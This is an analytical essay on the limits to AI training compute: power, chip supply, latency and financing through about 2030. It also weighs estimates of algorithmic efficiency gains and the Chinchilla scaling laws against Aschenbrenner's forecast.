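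The chips would cost more than the run. In 2024, an H100 sold for about $30,000 and rented for about $2 an hour, so renting one for nine months cost about $13,000, less than half the purchase price. At the same ratio, someone would have to buy more than $2 trillion of chips for a $1 trillion run. Wages worldwide total about $60 trillion a year. Investors might provide $2 trillion if they expected AI to take over much of the work those wages pay for, but they would need strong evidence by about 2030.

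### Electric power

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, a slightly larger increase than from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each physical limit would allow.

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
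|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power set the lowest limit on training compute. An H100 draws 700 watts, but cooling, networking and other equipment bring peak demand to 1,700 watts per chip. The 16,000 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B therefore needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute as that one. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long.

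27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 gigawatts

The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so 6 gigawatts is a small amount nationally, but getting that much power to one place in time is difficult. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, but a new transmission line takes about ten, and new plants were recently waiting an average of five years for permission to connect to the grid. Price is less of an obstacle. Epoch AI estimated that even if AI companies had to pay for the power plants themselves, power in 2030 would cost only about 40% as much as the chips.

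A company can get around a local power shortage by training one model at several sites. Epoch AI projected that US data centers would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and that ordinary computing would need 60 of those. If one company controlled a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put 80% of its share into a single training run, that run would have 8 gigawatts. A later study by Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, forecast that the largest runs of 2030 would use 4 to 16 gigawatts.

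By 2026, companies were building data centers faster than some of these concerns suggested. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that bigger sites take longer to build, and projected Meta's Hyperion data center for late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to reach full size by January 2028, and finds that companies can build gigawatt-scale sites in about two years. It also reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months from August 2024 to June 2026.

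Growth in the computing capacity of the largest site is now likely to pause. In November 2026 the largest known site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. In June, Epoch AI had expected no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would then reach about 3.5 million each, which would return the record to its trend.

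This pause does not by itself rule out Aschenbrenner's forecast. At Llama's utilization, Colossus 2 could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month, or about 70 GPT-4 training runs. A run two OOMs larger than GPT-4's would take about six weeks, and one three OOMs larger would take 14 months, or seven if the chips used lower-precision arithmetic. A year earlier, Lee (2025) found in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site of the time could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs in a month.

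However, a company is unlikely to devote a whole site to one run. SpaceXAI, which owns Colossus 2, shares it with Anthropic and the programming-tool company Cursor. Epoch AI found that training, experiments and serving customers each used about a third of the power for AI. With a third of Colossus 2, a two-OOM increase would still take only about four months, but a three-OOM increase would take well over a year.

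### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of very fast memory. The bottlenecks in production were the memory stacks and advanced packaging, the step that joins them to the processor. Memory makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026, and packaging plants need specially trained staff and complex machines from many suppliers. The silicon wafers on which the processors' circuits are printed, mostly by the Taiwanese company TSMC, were never the main shortage. Epoch AI calculated that the 2 million H100s expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of circuits.

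Epoch AI expected production of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match the speed of the chips used). If a single company could get a fifth of the world's supply, the total supply would have to be about 100 million H100-equivalents.

Supply is growing quickly toward that number. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and if the total stock grows at the same rate, it will pass 100 million in the autumn of 2027. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that shipments of Google's own chips from one supplier, Broadcom, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents.

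Growth of 2.5-fold is still slower than the growth of about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

The shortage will probably appear first in the AI companies' total computing budgets. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. If the price of computing falls as chips improve, even threefold growth in spending buys about 4.5 times as much compute each year, while supply grows 2.5-fold. At that pace, three companies that start with a quarter of the supply would need all of it by about the end of 2027. Unless chipmakers speed up, the companies' growth will have to slow toward that of supply by then.

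Training runs can keep growing for a while after that, because each is a small part of a company's compute budget. GPT-4.5's final run cost roughly $400 million (using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges), out of about $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. A company could make its largest run about ten times bigger with the chips it already has if it gave up most of its experiments, but it would lose much of the work that makes training more efficient.

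### Data movement and latency

A company with unlimited chips would still have trouble moving data between them fast enough. Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows takes about 2*n*³ operations but involves only 3*n*² numbers, so a chip does more arithmetic for each number it fetches when the matrices are large. As more chips share the job, each gets a smaller block and does less arithmetic for each number it receives from the others, until the chips spend more time moving data than calculating.

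*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models training runs on the hardware of the time. According to a summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki, it found that runs become inefficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and hit a "latency wall" at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. If runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4, they will reach the first limit in late 2027 and the second in early 2032.

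Latency is the minimum delay before a result is available, however many chips share the work. Training software processes text in batches and has to finish one batch, and adjust the parameters, before it starts the next. Within a batch, the calculation passes through the network's layers in order, once forward and once backward. A run therefore cannot be shorter than:

number of batches × number of layers × delay per layer

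Epoch AI estimates a delay of 13.7 microseconds for each matrix multiplication on chips within one server. Each layer requires four multiplications in each of two directions, for a total delay of about 110 microseconds per layer. Epoch AI rounds this up to 120 and assumes batches of 60 million tokens. Under these assumptions, the largest model a company could train in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters.

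Such a model would usually be trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 14 quadrillion tokens in all, split into about 233 million batches. A nine-month run allows a tenth of a second per batch, enough for a forward and backward pass through about 800 layers. The run would total 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Signals between servers take longer, and in a cluster of 300 million H100s they would raise the delay per layer to about 400 microseconds, which lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

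Engineers can raise this limit. Larger batches would reduce the number of sequential steps, although beyond a certain size further increases help much less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conjecture that the useful batch size grows as models improve, which would allow runs about ten times larger. Putting more chips in each server would shorten the delays and also help with the earlier problem of moving data. The threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP therefore mainly reflects the hardware of 2024 and may not hold in 2027.

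Data centers can be far apart and still support very large training runs. If a company linked sites across the United States with an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber, synchronizing them would take about 110 milliseconds after each batch, which leaves time for 240 million batches in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per batch, this would allow a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The links would need far more capacity than a single present-day network switch provides, but Epoch AI thinks companies can add fiber and switches at a modest cost compared with the chips.

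### Money

Epoch AI's 2024 study took no position on whether anyone would pay for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion when it had the capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the 20 million H100-equivalents needed for the run would cost $1 trillion. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, the cost falls to perhaps $250 billion by the end of 2029. That estimate may be too low, since buildings and power lines do not get cheaper the way chips do.

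The AI companies' own budgets are growing quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But five older companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. So far they have paid for much of it from their other businesses.

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the five companies' combined capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw down their savings to build more. They are profitable and can borrow a great deal, but lenders will want to see AI revenue grow about as fast as the debt.

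Chip supply depends on the same money. The computing power sold is growing 2.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar is improving by 49% a year, so the world's spending on AI chips is rising by nearly 70% a year. If buyers cannot keep that up, TSMC and the memory makers will not build the factories needed to sustain this growth.

### Which limit comes first

In 2024 Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit on training compute and chip manufacturing the second. The 2026 evidence supports this ranking for single sites. The successors to Colossus 2 are not expected until late 2027 because of the time needed to build and power a data center. But this limit delays growth by only a year or so, and a company can avoid part of the delay by linking several sites.

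Money looks like the first limit that could cause a lasting slowdown, most likely between 2027 and 2029. The largest buyers are running out of their own cash. By about then, AI companies will no longer be able to expand much faster than the chip supply, and training runs will be near their maximum length. A large rise in AI revenue would postpone the slowdown, so its date is uncertain. Latency would become a hard limit only in the 2030s.

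Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic and argues that growth in compute, investment, power and hardware can all continue to 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible causes of a slowdown. The training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI forecast in 2024 is still within reach. Starting from Grok 4, the compute of the largest training run has to grow about threefold a year to reach that level by the end of 2030. If no one has trained anything larger than Grok 4 by the end of 2026, the required rate rises to 4.5-fold a year.

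### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

*Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that rate, it would take 20 to 25 years to match the growth of the six years after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The essay suggests that the next major advance could take decades if models from around 2030 lack the crucial abilities and reasoning training does not add new abilities that are general enough.

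We would expect a slowdown of this size if spending stopped growing and only the chips improved. Fivefold yearly growth in training compute is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, while a 49% yearly improvement in chips is 0.17, about a quarter as much.

Effective compute would slow much less, because better algorithms would continue to add to it. Genewein and colleagues multiply hardware gains of 1.5, investment growth of 2.5 and algorithmic gains of 3 to get about 11-fold growth a year. If investment stays flat, the other two still give:

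1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times a year, or 0.65 OOM

The five OOMs in Aschenbrenner's second jump take a little under five years at the full rate and about seven and a half with flat investment. This is the mildest version of a slowdown, since it assumes that researchers keep finding better algorithms at the same pace even when their compute for experiments stops growing.

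## Algorithmic efficiency: better results from the same compute

Besides growth in training compute, Aschenbrenner's forecast relies on algorithmic efficiency improving by 0.5 OOM a year. Suppose an old training method needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁴. The new method is three times as efficient. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method therefore has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount the old method would need to produce an equally good model. The efficiency gain is always relative to some older method, and the calculation assumes that the gain is the same for small and large runs.

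### Early estimates

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tracked the least compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network that classifies the photographs in ImageNet. By 2019, a newer network could match it with one forty-fourth of the compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made hardware only 11 times as efficient over the same period.

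Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) pointed out in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that this result depends heavily on the performance target. Old networks can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. They may never reach a hard target with any amount of compute, so better algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress. The choice of target could change the estimated rate of algorithmic progress by about a factor of ten.

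Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted one formula to the published results of many networks. The formula predicts accuracy from compute, the number of training images and the year of publication, and they treated the effect of the year as algorithmic progress. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times a year (2^(12/9)), or 0.4 OOM.

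Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same idea to text. They collected the losses on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In their formula, each parameter and each training token counts for a fixed percentage more every year. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months). That is 0.45 OOM a year (about 0.26 to 0.72).

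Extended over 2014 to 2023, this rate gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times. Training compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Ho and colleagues could not directly observe an efficiency gain of even 10,000 times anywhere in their data, and they warned that some improvements might help only large models or only small ones. They also could not separate the effect of better training data from the effect of better use of the same data.

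### Estimates since 2024

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores in place of loss. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability and placed 179 models on it. To find out what compute alone contributes, they looked at Meta's Llama models, because the members of each Llama generation share a training recipe but differ in size. On average, ability rose by 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The best models improved by a further 0.297 points a year that growth in compute did not explain. The efficiency gain that would produce this improvement is:

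e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9 times a year

The plausible range for the yearly gain is 1 to 50 times, mainly because the estimated value of compute differs across the three Llama generations. The estimated gain is about 4 times a year using Llama 2 and about 20 using Llama 3.1.

The highest estimate is 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The paper tracks the least compute anyone has used to match a given level of ability. Companies that are catching up can use less compute by training a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities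 with 3% of the training compute. Distillation helps much less when a company is trying to build the best model in the world, so catch-up rates are too high for Aschenbrenner's purpose.

Published estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from 1.1 to 300 times. After reviewing them, Anson Ho of Epoch AI made a best guess of 10 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He also reported that his own 2024 study assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and that correcting for this could make the rate up to nine times slower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 6 times. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about 4 times a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found a gain of only 1.6 times a year when data and model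 size stay fixed.

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 0.2 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5 times | 0.4 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 0.45 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark scores | 6 times | 0.8 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10 times | 1.0 |
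| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 times | 1.2–1.8 |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | 0.2 |

Substituting the higher figures for Aschenbrenner's 0.5 OOM would count some gains twice, because several of them include post-training, which he counts separately as unhobbling. More recent progress is even harder to separate by source. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, but a plot of loss against release date cannot show how much of the drop came from efficiency and how much from compute.

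### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain

If language models became 22,000 times as efficient, it should be possible to identify the improvements responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do this through experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

The researchers began with ablations, changing one part of a system at a time and measuring the effect. Starting from a small modern transformer, they swapped individual components for older versions, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) or the method of encoding word order, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the transformer itself, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements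 partly overlap.

Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other research for three things they had not tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token.

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76 times

This leaves a gap of about 290-fold between the list and the estimate of 22,000. They suspected that the missing gains appear only in larger models, and tested this by training networks of several sizes. They compared transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design that reads text one token at a time. The sizes ranged from about 1.6 million parameters to 20 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. For each design, they fitted a curve to the best loss at each amount of compute *C*:

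loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α, which determines how quickly the rest falls, was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in *C* multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one.

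A "retro" transformer without the main refinements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. Those refinements therefore help about equally at every size tested.

The other change whose value grows with scale is Chinchilla rebalancing. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should grow equally fast, and they demonstrated this with a model named Chinchilla. The two rules give similar results for runs of about 10²⁰ FLOP but diverge for larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit from DeepMind's formula, without knowing which rule each developer had followed.

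They extrapolated all these gains to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain over an LSTM in 2023 | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 2.55 |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 times | 0.57 |
| Everything else | 2.6 times | 0.41 |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 3.53 |

The top two rows account for 88% of the total, measured in OOMs. An earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated to 2025 compute, put their share at 91%, according to the forum post *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the gap could come from data, small untested improvements, or errors in the fitted exponents.

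Those errors could be large. The biggest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curve has to hold for another five OOMs. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860 times. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across this range, so that conclusion is more certain than the total of 3,360.

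Other work also finds gains that grow with scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes multi-query attention, a way to save memory, as nearly useless in small models but valuable in large ones. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range, helps at every size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute. One reports a sevenfold advantage for runs of 10²² FLOP, well above the constant factor of two that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

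### Compute or time?

The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year during the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, so anything that rises with compute would also have risen steadily with time. The formula in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues contains a term for the year, which would pick up the transformer's growing advantage as if researchers had kept finding new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured progress follows compute rather than time.

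The measured rate then depends on which older method is used for comparison. As mixture-of-experts transformers get larger, their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, a growth rate of zero. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner because he is forecasting improvement over GPT-4, which was already a transformer. The only efficiency gains relevant to his forecast are improvements on the methods used for GPT-4, and a trend that starts in 2012 may overstate how quickly those arrive.

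Adding two trend lines can produce a wrong forecast. For example, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a company adopts this method at the smaller scale, then increases its training runs to the larger scale over several years and discovers nothing else.

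| | At 10²⁰ FLOP | At 10²⁵ FLOP | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ | 5 OOMs |
| Efficiency gain | 1.1 times | 4 times | 0.56 OOM |
| Effective compute | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 5.56 OOMs |

The sum is correct, and a forecaster who sees only the totals will find steady trends in both compute and efficiency. If the company then stops enlarging its runs, the efficiency trend will go flat, because all of its rise came from the growth in compute, but the forecaster will expect it to keep rising. Adding the two trends gives a good forecast only while both conditions that produced them continue.

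### How large the effect is in practice

Davidson thinks that the effect is small in the way AI companies probably measure their own progress. In another example with invented numbers, a company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and newer algorithms. It estimates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model:

10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3 times

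To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5 times. The correction lowers the yearly gain by about a quarter, from 0.52 to 0.40 OOM.

The correction is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two models, so a new algorithm could become only slightly more valuable. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the figures that would show whether he is right. His argument also does not justify the estimate Aschenbrenner used, which covers 11 years and a far larger increase in compute.

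For a period of that length, Forethought uses the first version of the Gundlach study. In that version, efficiency rises 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 if compute grows as it did, but only 155-fold if every run stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Holding compute fixed lengthens efficiency's doubling time from about 7 months to about 13, which slows progress from roughly 0.5 to 0.3 OOM a year. Even the slower rate depends mostly on one invention, the transformer, and without another like it, progress at fixed compute would be slower still.

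### Better data or better models

Besides scale, another explanation for the speed of measured progress is that "algorithmic" progress consists largely of better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) points to AI companies' spending on data, with the labeling firms Scale AI and Surge AI each earning around $1 billion a year. He suspects that Llama 2, from 2023, would still beat the much newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that, and newer training data concentrates on skills people care about.

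Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the idea directly. They took published recipes for building a model and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in network design, optimizers and training schedules. The collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and whose makers trained a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model.

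Patel and Han then trained models on combinations of old and new recipes with old and new data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They could not compare the models by loss, since loss depends on the text. Instead, they averaged scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the data of 2025 gave the same improvement as 12.0 times more compute, while the newer recipes were worth 3.7 times. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, and simply adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. (This has nothing to do with the 88% in the Gundlach study.)

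If the gains multiply, the total over six years is:

12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44 times, or about 1.9 times a year

That is 0.27 OOM a year, close to Forethought's figure for runs of fixed size and about half of Aschenbrenner's rate. The recipes alone contributed less than 0.1 OOM a year.

Patel and Han doubt that the same split holds for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text. A large one can learn from almost any useful text, and strict filtering would leave so little that it would have to repeat the same pages dozens of times. They also think compute savings are the wrong measure of what better designs achieved. Many of those designs kept very large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that experiments with small models don't show. Their result is good evidence about small public models but weaker evidence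 about what drives progress at OpenAI or Anthropic. If data turns out to be the main source of progress there too, future gains will depend partly on how much useful text remains and how well models can learn from text written by other models.

### Was 0.5 OOM a year a fair premise?

Aschenbrenner's estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves by 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year was a reasonable summary of the research available in June 2024. The two central estimates were 0.4 and 0.45 OOM, which he rounded up slightly. In Situational Awareness, he expected improvements to become harder to find but thought rising spending on research would compensate. Later estimates for leading models are mostly higher. Experiments at small, fixed scale give about half his rate, but they leave out post-training and any methods that companies keep secret. A rate of 0.5 OOM a year therefore still looks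 reasonable for 2023 to 2027, provided training compute keeps growing.

The premise is much weaker as a trend that continues regardless of compute. On the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use, flat investment would cut the growth of compute from 0.57 to 0.18 OOM a year. Suppose that half of the efficiency gain depends on growing compute and shrinks in proportion:

efficiency: 0.25 + (0.25 × 0.18 / 0.57) ≈ 0.33 OOM a year

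effective compute: 0.18 + 0.33 = 0.51 OOM a year

Aschenbrenner's five orders of magnitude would then take about ten years, compared with seven and a half if efficiency kept improving at its old pace. If the whole efficiency gain depended on compute, they would take about 15 years.

The 15-year case is probably too pessimistic. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before its February 2026 review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. AI systems that take over part of the research might also find improvements faster. But a company that cannot enlarge its training runs will have trouble recognizing some of the best ideas. The performance gap between an LSTM and a transformer is much smaller at 10¹⁵ FLOP than at 10²², and a future method whose advantage also grows with scale could look like a failure in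 every experiment the company can run.

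## Scaling laws and diminishing returns

Growth in compute and efficiency determines how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute a company can add. Aschenbrenner also assumes that models get reliably better with each added OOM. The best evidence for this is scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's pretraining loss from its size, training data and compute. Critics use the same formulas to argue that each OOM improves models less than the one before.

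### Kaplan's power laws

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues found three such laws by training transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, if only model size limits the result

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, if only data does

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, if only compute does

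L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and C the compute in petaflop-days, each 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The exponents matter more than the large constants, because the constants depend on how the software splits text into tokens. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. Ten times more compute multiplies it by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, a fall of 11%. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude.

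The scaling law cannot hold forever, because the formula approaches a loss of zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their laws eventually contradict each other. If most new compute goes into larger models and data grows slowly, as they advised, then at about 10⁴ petaflop-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for so little text. The laws had to fail by about that point, give or take an order of magnitude. That amount of compute is less than three times GPT-3's and less than a twentieth of GPT-4's.

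### The Chinchilla formula

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted one formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra error from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra error from training on only D tokens. The last two terms together are the reducible loss.

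The formula explains why Chinchilla beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with about the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens. With the published fit, its reducible loss is 0.05 from limited size plus 0.22 from limited data. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, so the two terms are 0.09 and 0.14. The total falls from 0.27 to 0.23. Chinchilla also scored 67.6% on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

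Given ten times as much compute, Kaplan and colleagues would make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues would increase each about 3.2-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how training adjustments shrink over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Kaplan and colleagues also worked mostly with small models and, as Gundlach and colleagues note, did not count the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

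### The corrected constants

The published constants were also wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data for 240 runs from a chart in the DeepMind paper. They read size and compute from each point's position and loss from its color, then refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the new estimate |
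|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The DeepMind paper rounded β to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. More seriously, the team averaged the fitting errors over its runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the fitting software stopped too early, as a lead author later confirmed. The averaging also produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

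The original constants imply that a model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself was trained on 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, which agrees with two other methods in the DeepMind paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the original advice on dividing a compute budget between model size and data. Predictions of the loss at a much larger budget are less certain.

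### From compute to loss

Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed budget C, a company that makes its model 1% larger has to use about 1% less data. The larger model lowers the size term by α percent of its value, and the lost data raises the other term by β percent of its value. At the best split, these two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two terms therefore stay in the same proportion at every budget, which means they shrink at the same rate. If the best model size grows as C^a, the best amount of data grows as C^(1−a), and equal shrinkage requires:

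αa = β(1 − a), so a = β/(α + β)

Each term falls as C^(−αa), and so does their sum:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 30% with the original constants, which give an exponent of −0.155, and by 34% with the corrected constants.

The table applies the formula to three budgets: GPT-2's estimated compute, GPT-4's estimated compute, and five OOMs more than GPT-4's. The losses are calculated rather than measured, and show what a perfectly balanced model would achieve on DeepMind's text with DeepMind's 2022 methods. The real GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, while the formula recommends 4 to 6 billion for its budget.

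| Budget (FLOP) | Loss, original constants | Reducible part | Loss, corrected constants | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-sized (4 × 10²¹) | 2.179 | 0.486 | 2.199 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4-sized (2.1 × 10²⁵) | 1.822 | 0.129 | 1.900 | 0.083 |
| Five OOMs larger (2.1 × 10³⁰) | 1.715 | 0.022 | 1.828 | 0.011 |

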